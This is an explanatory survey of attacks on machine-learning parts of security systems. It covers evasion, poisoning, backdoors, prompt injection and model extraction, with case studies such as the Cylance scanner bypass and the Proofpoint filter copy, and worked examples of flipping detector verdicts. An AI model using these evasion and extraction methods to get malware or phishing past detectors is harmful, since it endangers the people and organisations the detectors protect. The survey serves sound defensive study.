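# Attacks on the machine-learning parts of security and cryptographic systems

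## Where learned models sit in security and cryptography, and how they can be attacked

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a virus scanner this way, engineers collect many files labelled harmless or malicious, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers mostly match the labels. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of machine learning in security to experiments with intrusion detection in 1999. A *learned component* is any part of a security system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A *pipeline* is the chain of steps from raw input (a file, a signal, a log) to a security decision.

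A learned model's answers rest on statistical patterns in its training examples, so an attacker can search for inputs on which those patterns give the wrong answer, without having to find a bug in the code or break any encryption. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. It began with spam filters in the mid-2000s, when two groups showed that small changes of wording got spam past the simple filters of the day. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object to the common habit of dating the field from 2014, when image-recognition networks turned out to have the same weakness. The usual reference for terms is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), who counted more than 11,000 papers on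 the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

### The path of a file

Microsoft Defender Antivirus is a convenient example because Microsoft publishes a list of its parts. When a user downloads a program, small models on the user's computer judge it within milliseconds, with separate models for Windows programs, PDF files, Office macros and several kinds of script. Alongside these models, written rules compare the file's characteristics with those of known malware, and an emulator unpacks disguised code to examine how it would behave. If the program starts, a behaviour monitor blocks certain activities according to predetermined rules.

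When these parts detect an unfamiliar file, the computer sends the file or a description of it to Microsoft's cloud service, where trained models make most of the decisions. Some models use only the description, and others combine their results. A deep neural network examines the file's full contents while the computer prevents it from being opened. In a step called detonation, the service runs the file in a sandbox (an isolated machine where it can do no harm), and more neural networks classify its behaviour. Expert-written rules make up a small part of the cloud service's methods. Microsoft warns that customers who disable the sending of samples lose detonation and rely on the description only.

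On 24 October 2017, a user in St. Petersburg downloaded ransomware that had been released that day and was disguised as a Flash update. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) reports that the scanner on the computer flagged the file as suspicious and queried the cloud. Several models there agreed, but not with a high enough probability to block the file, so the cloud service had the computer lock it, upload it and wait. A model of this kind produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. An attacker can therefore get malware through even if it looks quite suspicious, provided that its score stays under the threshold at every stage.

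Trained models are also used later in the pipeline to help decide whether an alarm was worth raising, including alarms that another model may have helped raise. Microsoft now offers an agent that uses a large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text that takes in and produces text) to classify emails that employees report as suspicious. A related Microsoft agent gives verdicts, with written reasons, on email alerts and, in a preview version, on some cloud alerts. For email alerts, it can also take in feedback that human analysts have approved.

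### The path of a key

Learned models are much less common in the handling of cryptographic keys. A device draws the key from a source of random numbers, stores it in a chip and feeds it to a cipher, most often the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES processes 16 bytes at a time through 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length. The rounds replace bytes using a fixed table, shuffle and mix them, and add in material from the key. The US government published the table and all the steps in 2001. None of the numbers in them come from training, so AES contains no learned model for an attacker to fool.

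Vassilev and colleagues contrast modern cryptography, which often rests on algorithms with formal proofs of security, with the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, which have no comparable proofs. The contrast is less sharp for AES, which has no such proof either. People trust AES because more than two decades of public attempts have produced no practical break. That is still a much stronger basis for trust than exists for a learned detector, since researchers have broken most published defences for learned models, often within months.

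Learned models are used in the parts of a system that surround the cipher. Before a chip goes on sale, a laboratory may train a neural network on recordings of its power use to find out whether they reveal the key. Physical information that depends on a secret key is called a side channel. In quantum key distribution, where two parties build a shared key out of very faint pulses of light, researchers have proposed models that check the equipment's readings for signs of an attack. Apple designed a system in which a neural network, NeuralHash, reduced each photo to a short code, and a cryptographic protocol compared the code with those of known illegal images. An attack on one of these models can let a leaky chip pass its test, make a compromised link look secure, or make the wrong photo produce a match, all without breaking the underlying mathematics.

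Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter (2001; journal version 2002), in *Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks*, proposed a well-known scheme in which two parties use neural networks to agree on a secret key. Each party runs a small network with secret weights on the same public random inputs, announces one output bit, and adjusts its weights whenever the two bits differ. After about 400 exchanged bits, the two sets of weights were exact opposites and could serve as a key. In simulation, an eavesdropper training an identical network needed about 125 times as long, but the inventors had no mathematical proof of security. Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir (2002), in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*, broke the scheme in three ways. In the first, the eavesdropper runs 100 networks and, whenever one gives the wrong bit, reverses its hidden unit that was closest to undecided. In more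 than 90% of trials, at least one of the 100 synchronized with one party before the other party did. The second attack breeds a population of up to 2,500 networks and discards those with wrong outputs, and the third tracks the probability of every possible weight. Mislovaty, Klein and colleagues (2004), in *Security of neural cryptography*, reported that the protocol had held up against those attacks but that a large group of cooperating attackers had later recovered the key.

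### What the attacker touches

News stories often use "AI attack" for two different things. Schröer and colleagues separate "Adversarial AI", in which a model is the target, from "Offensive AI", in which a model is the weapon. Using a language model to write convincing phishing emails is offensive AI, while editing a virus by hand until a learned scanner passes it is adversarial AI, even though the attacker uses no AI. An attack can also be both. In January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed the MIT Spam Conference that one learned spam filter could be used to find which words to add to a message so that another learned filter would let it through. The two kinds of attack need different remedies. A phishing email written by a machine calls for much the same precautions as one written by a person, while an attack on a model calls for changes to the model or the system around it.

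The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on models partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system useless (a breach of availability), to make it give a particular wrong answer (integrity) or to extract information it should keep private (privacy). For models that generate text and images, a fourth goal is to get past the owner's restrictions on use. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls, which is probably more useful for a security pipeline because it shows where a defender could cut off access.

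An attacker who controls only the inputs can attempt *evasion*, which means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. Evasion can be as simple as wearing a mask. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, whose face recognition US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Language models are also open to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted context. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, works in much the same way, with text typed into a web form ending up running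 as a command. Schröer and colleagues point out that an ordinary spam classifier does not have this problem because it takes no instructions.

Other attacks begin before the model goes into service. *Poisoning* means corrupting the training data so that the resulting model fails in a way the attacker wants. Around 2016 spammers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's filter, which Google kept updating on newly received mail. Poisoning can also create a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes the model's output only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had picked. Developers can also inherit a backdoor, since many start from a model that someone else has trained, and researchers have found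 that some backdoors survive further training by the new owner.

A supplied model can also carry ordinary malicious code. In early 2024, researchers found over 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose files ran malicious code when loaded. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that conventional break-ins like these are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, at least for someone who already has access to the system. This is a good reason to be careful with laboratory results, but the argument is weaker for antivirus scanners and email filters. They accept files and messages from strangers, so every attacker has access to the input.

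The remaining attacks use the model's answers. In *model extraction*, the attacker sends many queries and builds a working copy from the replies. Theoretical results show that an attacker cannot recover an exact copy from answers alone, and that even a copy that always gives the same answers is, in general, computationally infeasible to build. Attackers seldom need either, because they can practise on a rough copy that makes similar mistakes. Privacy attacks use the answers to learn about the training data. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular record was in the training set, typically by checking whether the model's confidence on that record is unusually high.

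### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its structure, parameters and training data, while a *black-box* attack assumes access only to its outputs. The taxonomy calls the many real situations in between *grey-box*. For example, an attacker may know which features of a file a detector measures but not how it weighs them. The attacker's access can vary within one product. An antivirus program's small models are on every customer's computer, including attackers' computers, whereas its cloud models only return verdicts.

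Many white-box attacks are unrealistic, but researchers use them to find out how bad the worst case is. This follows the practice in cryptography of assuming that the attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. A learned detector has no equivalent of the key, because even if its owner keeps the weights private, each answer reveals a little about them.

If a model returns a score, a black-box attacker can change an input slightly, see whether the score moves, and repeat. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so limiting queries gives only modest protection. An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, use full knowledge of it to craft an adversarial example, and send that example to the real system, which takes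 few or no queries to the target beforehand. This depends on *transfer*, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box attack takes one line of mathematics. During training, a *loss* function measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the *gradient* of the loss gives, for each number in play, the direction and rate at which changing it would change the loss. Training uses the gradient to adjust the model and make the loss smaller. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, left the model alone and adjusted the input to make the loss larger:

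x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Here x is the original input, a list of numbers, and x′ is the altered one. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, +1 or −1, for each number. Every number therefore moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error.

A linear model shows why this works. Suppose a detector measures three features of a file, multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 1, adds the results, and calls the file malicious if the total is above zero. A malicious file with the features (1, 1, 1) scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the detector catches it. For a malicious file the loss grows as the score falls, so the method moves each feature against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.6:

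| Feature | Weight | Old value | New value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Second | −1 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The score drops by 2.4, from 2 to −0.4, and the label flips to harmless. The drop equals ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, 0.6 × (2 + 1 + 1), so any ε above 0.5 would have flipped the label. For a linear model, this method finds the change that lowers the score most within the limit. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving the score unchanged on average.

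A model with three features is a toy example, and 0.6 is a large change to a value of 1. But for the same ε, the score drops further as the number of features grows. If n features have weights of average size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. With 1,000 features of average weight 1, a score of 2 falls below zero once ε passes 0.002. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this accumulation of tiny changes explains adversarial examples in general, because neural networks behave nearly linearly over short distances. Before their paper, many researchers had blamed extreme non-linearity.

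A linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong when the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. With the same limit, a neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Images computed to fool one network also transferred to another that the attack had not used, causing a 40.9% error rate. Later attacks mostly repeat the step many times with smaller changes. Defenders use the same formula to produce inputs for *adversarial training*, which trains a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels.

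The method suits images unusually well because almost any grid of pixels is a valid image. A program, however, must still run after the attacker changes it, and it can contain only whole instructions.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A detector can make two kinds of error. It can pass something harmful (a *missed attack*) or flag something harmless (a *false alarm*). A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of each an attacker has caused.

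A detector that receives 1,000 malicious files a day and catches 99% of them misses 10. If an attack cuts the detection rate to 60%, it misses 400. The rate has fallen by about two-fifths, but forty times as much malware gets through, and the missed files are the ones that do damage. The original 99% also applied only to files that nobody had shaped to defeat this particular detector. An attacker who finds a change that works will apply it to every file they send, so the detection rate for that attacker's files may be close to zero while the published average hardly changes.

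False alarms become a serious problem when there are many harmless files. Suppose 100,000 harmless files arrive on the same day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms beside 990 real detections, and a team of analysts can probably cope. If an attacker pushes the rate to 5%, there are 5,000 false alarms, which is about five in six of all alarms. The analysts will start to ignore the detector, raise its threshold or switch it off, and any of these lets real malware through. Smith and Ingram list flooding a system with false positives among the aims that attackers now pursue against AI systems, along with slowing it down.

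By 2008, researchers had shown how to attack spam filters through their training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which the spam contains long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. Once the filter has trained on enough of these messages, correctly labeled as spam, it begins to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam and to reject genuine mail. The attacker wants to make the filter so unreliable that its owner stops using it, and does not care whether any particular message arrives.

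## Malware disguised to pass a learned virus scanner

On 18 July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get almost any malicious program past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product whose file scanner was a neural network. Its researchers, who described themselves as "not AI experts", copied text from a popular computer game and added it to the end of each malicious file, without having to rewrite any malware.

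### How the Cylance scanner reached a score

The scanner was static, meaning it judged a file without running it. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers reverse-engineered the product. Its logs recorded a score for each program, from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, scored −852 after the researchers changed one byte of it, and the scanner still detected it. They then worked out how to run the scoring code by itself, which let them test as many files as they liked on their own computer.

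The scanner first extracted a file's properties, such as the number of its sections, the date in its header and the functions it imports from Windows. It compared each property with known values, and a match raised or lowered some of the file's *features*, a list of 7,000 numbers. It compared the date alone with 3,523 ranges. Three matrix multiplications then turned the 7,000 features into 256 numbers, those into another 256, and those into the score.

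Many of these properties are hard to change without breaking the program, but anyone can add text to a file. The scanner looked up every piece of readable text in a large table, and each match changed the features. The researchers needed to know which text made a file look harmless. They found a clue in a separate part of the product, a short list of known programs that could override the neural network's score when a file closely resembled one of them. One entry was an online game. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added the game because the scanner once flagged it by mistake, and had later retrained the network to recognise it as harmless. If so, the game's text would weigh heavily towards a harmless verdict. The researchers bought the game, extracted its text and added it to Mimikatz, and the score rose from −852 to 999.

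Windows never executes the added text, so the malware ran as before. The trick worked on all ten programs in a list of the most common malware for May 2019. When the researchers added the text several times to each file in a larger set of 384 malicious files, the scanner classified 88.54% of them as harmless. The researchers needed full access to the product to find the text, but could then disguise new files without querying it.

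Skylight published the bypass without giving BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, time to prepare a fix, according to Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass*. Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) replied that this was "not a universal bypass" because it defeated only one component, and only in certain circumstances. However, Skylight had run disguised malware on machines protected by the product, and nothing had blocked it. BlackBerry added checks for tampering to the code that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carry too much of the weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

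In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives Cylance's estimated success rate of 50% and the researchers' figure of about 85%. It says the attack would take little effort either way. CERT/CC expected the fix to stop this particular text but thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave enough room for tampering. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs, a testing firm, later tried the same technique and some others on the updated product at the company's request, and that it detected every variation. Skylight said in September that the trick still worked on the home edition.

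### The constraints on a real attack

The fast gradient sign method changes a list of numbers, but a malware author has to change a file and then see which numbers result. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard formulation of this difficulty, calling the real objects the *problem space* and the lists of numbers the *feature space*. With programs, unlike images, there is usually no way to work backwards from a list of features to a file, and many lists correspond to no working program.

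Let z be a malicious program, φ the procedure that turns a program into features, and f a score that is above zero for malware. T stands for a sequence of changes to the program. The attacker tries to solve this problem:

minimise f(φ(T(z))), over every T that meets four constraints

Attackers disguising malware are limited to changes they can make to the program, for instance adding code but not removing it. The modified program must still do the same thing as the original. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice the attacker checks this by running tests. The result must also look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes must survive any processing that happens before the program reaches the model, such as a tool that strips out code that never runs. An earlier attack on Android detectors did not meet this last requirement. It added permission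 requests to an app's list of declarations, and a defender could remove them by checking which permissions the app really used.

Even an allowed change tends to alter more than the attacker intended. A new function call needs valid inputs and may bring in other libraries, which add their own features. If the attacker wants to change features x by δ, the finished program has features x + δ + η, where η stands for these side effects. They can raise or lower the scanner's score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a successful attack on the feature values also exists. The reverse does not hold, so editing feature lists alone does not show that anyone could build the malware. They counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, of which roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many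 of those worked only with features.

One attack targeted DREBIN, a detector that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an Android app contains and gives each a weight. Researchers with full knowledge of the detector cut pieces of code out of harmless apps, along with whatever the code needed to run, and transplanted them into malicious apps. The attack only adds code, so it leaves the malicious part intact. In experiments on a collection of 170,000 apps, it evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads the weight over more components. Disguising an app took minutes on average.

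Similar constraints apply to attacks on network intrusion detectors, which search traffic for signs of an attack. Many detectors work from a summary of each connection, with features such as the number of packets, the number of bytes and the average packet size. These numbers depend on each other, so an adversarial example that halves the average packet size without changing the other two describes a connection that cannot exist. Packets also need correct checksums and sequence numbers, or the receiving computer will discard them, and the attacker controls only one side of the connection. The attacker can still pad packets, split them or send them more slowly, though this may spoil an attack that depends on speed. CERT/CC mentioned "some evidence" in 2019 that deception remains relatively easy despite the structure of network traffic. But if an experiment edits the summaries directly, its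 success rate is at best an upper limit on what an attacker could do with real packets.

### Why adding harmless content works

Suppose a scanner gives points for what it finds in a program and flags any total above zero. The last column describes a legitimate game that checks other programs' memory to catch cheats.

| Feature | Points | Malware | Disguised malware | Harmless game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
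| Imports a function for reading other programs' memory | +3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Contains packed code | +2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Text common in commercial software | −1 each | none | 6 pieces | 8 pieces |
| Total | | 5 | −1 | −3 |

To remove the five points rather than offset them, the attacker would have to rewrite the malware to work without those features. Adding six pieces of text is far less work. All the evidence against the program is still in the file, but the additions outweigh it. Without negative points, the scanner would flag the game, so they are not a design error.

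*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that a common type of neural-network detector is little less vulnerable than one that sums points. Its input is a list of which features are present in the file, and its first layer adds together one column of weights for each of them. Harmless features can therefore cancel out suspicious ones before the later layers receive anything.

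Herzog and colleagues tested this on 224,965 Android apps from the Google Play store, using five attacks that could each insert as many as 100 code fragments from harmless apps. The weakest attacker picked fragments at random and learned only whether the detector still flagged the app, which takes at most about 100 queries. Against detectors that count harmless features in an app's favour, this attack worked on average for 62.3% of the malware the detectors had caught. An attacker with full knowledge of the model succeeded 96.4% of the time. These rates are based on precomputed effects of each fragment on the features, as the researchers did not build and run every disguised app. Real attackers would probably do somewhat worse, especially when inserting 100 fragments.

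### Attacks on current Windows scanners

When a scanner provides no usable gradient, attackers can train a neural network to imitate it and use the imitation's gradient instead. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes such an attack on a detector that uses only the list of Windows functions a program imports. The attack adds imports that are typical of a chosen kind of harmless software. With 20 added imports, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 87.5% to 30%. The data set was small, at 3,799 programs. On VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with about 70 antivirus products, an average of 54.5% fewer products flagged the altered files. The products that still flagged a file would protect the computers running them.

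Another approach is trial and error. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) describes several such tools, including MAB-Malware, which needs to know only whether the scanner flagged a file. MAB-Malware makes changes such as adding harmless content to unused space or replacing instructions with equivalent ones, and learns from the results which changes tend to work. When a file passes, the tool removes any unnecessary changes to lower the risk of having broken the program. Its developers reported success rates of 74% to 97% against open-source learned detectors and 32% to 48% against commercial products.

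The changes such a tool learns to make against one scanner often fail against another. AMG, a similar tool, had an evasion rate of 53.84% against the detector it trained on but only 2.31% against commercial products. A version that chose its changes at random did better against the commercial products, at 11.65%. *REPLICANT* (2026) tries to get around this problem by using a substitute model to learn which changes to make, and then also querying the real target.

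Košťál and Jureček used five tools to alter tens of thousands of malicious files and kept the best result for each file. They targeted a detector trained on EMBER, a public data set from 2018 that researchers have long used as a benchmark. In one collection, 98.4% of the 18,750 files that the detector had caught evaded it after alteration, as did 92.2% of 25,204 in another. These results are weak evidence about current scanners. The detector had recognised only 42.1% of the first collection before the attack, and nobody checked whether the altered files still ran. A detector trained on the newer EMBER2024 data recognised 97.6% of the same unaltered files. The tools had a relatively low success rate against this newer detector, even though the researchers had retrained one tool to target it. Most of the ten leading antivirus products they selected also resisted the attack well.

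*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer data set, built from 3.2 million files collected between September 2023 and December 2024. The accompanying software represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers, including how often each byte value occurs, what the headers contain, which functions the program imports and whether it has a valid-looking digital signature. The detector consists of 500 decision trees, each of which raises or lowers the program's score. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless files, the detector caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set.

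The data set also includes 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first. Joyce and colleagues measured the detector's performance with a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms over all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.57 on the set containing these files. Part of the fall, but not most of it, is due to malware making up only about 2% of this set, compared with half of the ordinary one, since false alarms lower the score more when malware is rare. In another test, on malware families that had not appeared in the training data, less than 1% of the files were malicious and a detector of the same design still scored 0.90. Whatever got the 6,315 files past the commercial products also seems to work on a model that the malware's writers had never seen.

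Some attacks have done much better against commercial products. The developers of MalwareTotal, one of the five tools that Košťál and Jureček ran, reported success rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two of them. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AVHunter, a system tested on 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and McAfee, using only their yes-or-no answers. AVHunter overwrites parts of a malicious file to find out which bytes a product's detection depends on, which took an average of 66.5 queries per file. The researchers then used about 100,000 malicious files to train a neural network for each product that predicts where the important bytes are in a new file. At that average, the training files require more than six million queries per product, but scanning on one's own copy is fast, so this would take only two or three days. The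 attacker can then, without further queries, encrypt the predicted bytes in a new file and have the program restore them when it runs.

When disguised in this way, 83.8% of the test files passed, and the rate for Windows Defender was 82.2%. The rates for two general-purpose attacks were 9.4% and 20.9%, but Yang and colleagues guided these attacks with the outputs of their own imitation models instead of those of the products, which may have put the attacks at a disadvantage. In a separate check on 48 programs, about 92% still worked after the change. The success rate fell by about seven percentage points on average in retests over seven months.

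This result is not good evidence about machine learning. For 93% of the files, detection depended on fewer than 20 points in the file, which suggests a written rule that looks for a fixed pattern. A learned model would normally use evidence from throughout the file. AVHunter sets aside files with more critical points, so it may well avoid the cases where a learned model produced the detection. The tests also covered only static scanning, and a product's behaviour monitor or cloud service might have stopped some of the disguised programs later.

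An attacker can use the same knowledge to cause false alarms. When Yang and colleagues copied the predicted bytes into harmless programs, nine of the 11 products began to flag them, on average 81% of the time.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

A defender can counter attackers who add harmless content by building a *monotonic* model, in which added content never lowers the score. In the example above, the simplest way to do this is to remove the negative points. The malware then scores 5 no matter how much text its author adds.

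*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), by Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, most of whom worked at the antivirus company Kaspersky, describes a detector that reads logs of what a program does as it runs. A new line in the log can never make the program look less suspicious, so malware can't hide its activity among harmless actions. The drawback is that suspicion of a harmless program can build up over a long run and never fall. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) lets the designer choose which features to restrict in this way, and in which direction. For example, a detector of fake social media accounts could guarantee that losing followers never makes an account look more genuine, so an attacker who wants to use that feature has to buy followers.

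Most general defences against adversarial examples guarantee protection only against small changes. This suits images better than programs, because a malware author can add megabytes of material to a program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) makes this objection and notes that smoothing, which bases a decision on many randomly altered copies of an input, significantly lowers a malware detector's accuracy. A monotonic model's guarantee has no size limit and holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

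But the game in the example now also scores 5, so the scanner has to flag both programs or neither. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that an early monotonic detector for Windows programs lost 13% of its detection rate over time, and proposes a narrower guarantee that applies only to malicious PDF files.

Herzog and colleagues' own detector, MalSets, is an attempt to lower this price. It describes each feature s of an app with 200 numbers, φ(s). Where an ordinary network would add these up over all the features, MalSets keeps only the largest value in each of the 200 positions:

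score = w · max φ(s) + b, with no negative number in w

Adding a feature can't lower any of the maxima, and none of the weights in w is negative, so the score can't fall. Because φ is learned during training, the model is more flexible than one in which every weight must be positive.

Most detectors use only a fixed list of features, but MalSets can also use features outside such a list, because it converts any feature's name into numbers with a general language model. This matters more for a monotonic model than for others. If a harmless app contains every feature that the detector uses from a malicious one, a monotonic detector must score the harmless app at least as high. Such a harmless app existed for 32% of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and for 3% when it could use every feature.

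None of the five attacks evaded a monotonic detector. The table shows how much this robustness lowered F1 when there was no attack. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The detectors learned from apps from 2021, received 400 new labels a month, and classified apps from July 2022 to December 2024.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version | Loss |
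|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (weighted sum) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

All the scores are low, partly because malware was only about a tenth of the apps and kept changing. Still, MalSets did better than ten of the twelve other detectors compared, most of which have no protection against added content. Whether a defender should accept the monotonic version's 20% loss depends on how much malware is disguised. When the attacker disguised every malicious app and the detectors retrained each month on the apps they had received, the ordinary version's score dropped from 48.1 to 36.7, slightly below the monotonic version's constant 38.4. The ordinary version will catch more if only a few malware authors disguise their apps.

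The guarantee also covers only additions. An attacker who encrypts the incriminating parts of a program, as Yang and colleagues did, removes evidence from the file, so a monotonic model's score can fall like any other model's. Herzog and colleagues left removal and obfuscation out of their tests. They also note that a monotonic model does not protect against an attacker who corrupts its training data.

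## Copying an email filter's scoring model, and how phishing pages get past detectors

Skylight Cyber could take the Cylance scanner apart because it ran the product on its own computer. An email filter usually runs on someone else's servers, and an outsider normally learns only whether a message arrived. In September 2019, at the security conference DerbyCon, Will Pearce and Nick Landers showed that a Proofpoint filter revealed much more. They called their attack Proof Pudding and released the code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019).

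### Scores in the email headers

Proofpoint's filter added its scores to email headers, the lines of technical information that most email programs hide. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how the scores could reach an outsider. The outsider writes to a nonexistent address at a company that uses the filter. The filter scores the message and passes it to the company's mail server, which finds no such mailbox and sends back a bounce message that includes the scores.

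MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit research organisation, lists the steps of the attack. Pearce and Landers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores from the headers. Of the several scores there, they chose "mlxlogscore" as the best measure of the filter's overall assessment of an email. It usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring word order, and then used this copy to find the most influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" went with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones. They used these findings to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

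An experienced spammer might have guessed that "unsub" counted against an email, but hardly anyone would have guessed that "tyson" did too. Its effect probably reflects a quirk of the filter's training emails.

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the public list of software flaws, describes a flaw that lets an attacker build a "copy-cat" model. Proofpoint rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate result, which the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the scoring engine had no role in detecting malware. It added that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, differs from this account, stating that the filter labels an email as spam if its overall score is too low. Proofpoint knows its own product best, but it also had a reason to play the problem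 down. The attack clearly changed a score in the real filter, but it is much less certain how often this would have put a malicious email in someone's inbox, and MITRE's case study gives no success rate.

### Copying a model step by step

Proof Pudding is an example of model extraction. The attacker begins by choosing inputs, which should resemble the ones they eventually want to get through, and records the target's answer to each. They then train a substitute model g to give the same answers, for instance by solving

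minimise Σ (g(xᵢ) − sᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the i-th input and sᵢ is the score that the target gave it. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, describe this as a gradual process, in which the attacker keeps querying the target and improving the substitute. The substitute does not have to work in the same way as the target inside, so long as it gives similar answers.

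Next, the attacker uses white-box methods, such as the fast gradient sign method, to find inputs that fool the substitute. MITRE notes that this kind of preparation is hard to prevent when it happens offline.

Finally, the attacker sends the inputs that fooled the substitute to the real system, relying on them to transfer. They are more likely to transfer than inputs made with an unrelated model because the substitute was trained on the target's outputs, including its mistakes. Transfer is less likely for inputs that differ a lot from the attacker's collected data, so it makes sense to test a few on the real system first.

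Another case in MITRE's catalogue shows that a detector's verdicts can be enough to train a substitute for it. Researchers scanned a collection of malicious and harmless files with a Kaspersky antivirus product and labelled each file with the detector's prediction. The model was in the cloud, but the product extracted the features on the user's computer, where the researchers could study the extraction. They trained a substitute on the labelled files, used its gradients to alter malware, and tested the altered files on the real product. Most of them evaded the model.

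### What a score gives away

A model that returns scores is much easier to copy than one that returns only verdicts. Take a linear filter that looks for n words:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the email contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and b (the bias) is the score of an email with none of the words. The attacker needs to find the n weights and b, which makes n + 1 unknowns. Each scored email gives one equation, so n + 1 suitable emails are enough to work out the whole model. The simplest choice is one email with none of the words and, for each word, one email with only that word.

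Suppose an invented filter looks for three words and blocks any email that scores below 450.

| Words in the email | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 500 | Delivered |
| "calculation" | 540 | Delivered |
| "software" | 460 | Delivered |
| "unsub" | 430 | Blocked |

Subtracting 500 from the other scores gives weights of +40, −40 and −70. The attacker can now predict the score of any combination without sending it. An email with both "unsub" and "calculation" would score 470, so adding "calculation" to the blocked email gets it delivered.

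If the filter returns only verdicts, an attacker can learn from the same four emails that "unsub" is enough to get a message blocked, but not that "calculation" helps or "software" hurts, because both of those emails arrive, just like the one with none of the words. A verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a score between 1 and 999 can carry almost ten. The attacker also can't learn the scale of the weights from verdicts, since doubling every weight, the bias and the threshold would leave every verdict unchanged. An attacker who only wants an email delivered doesn't need to know the scale.

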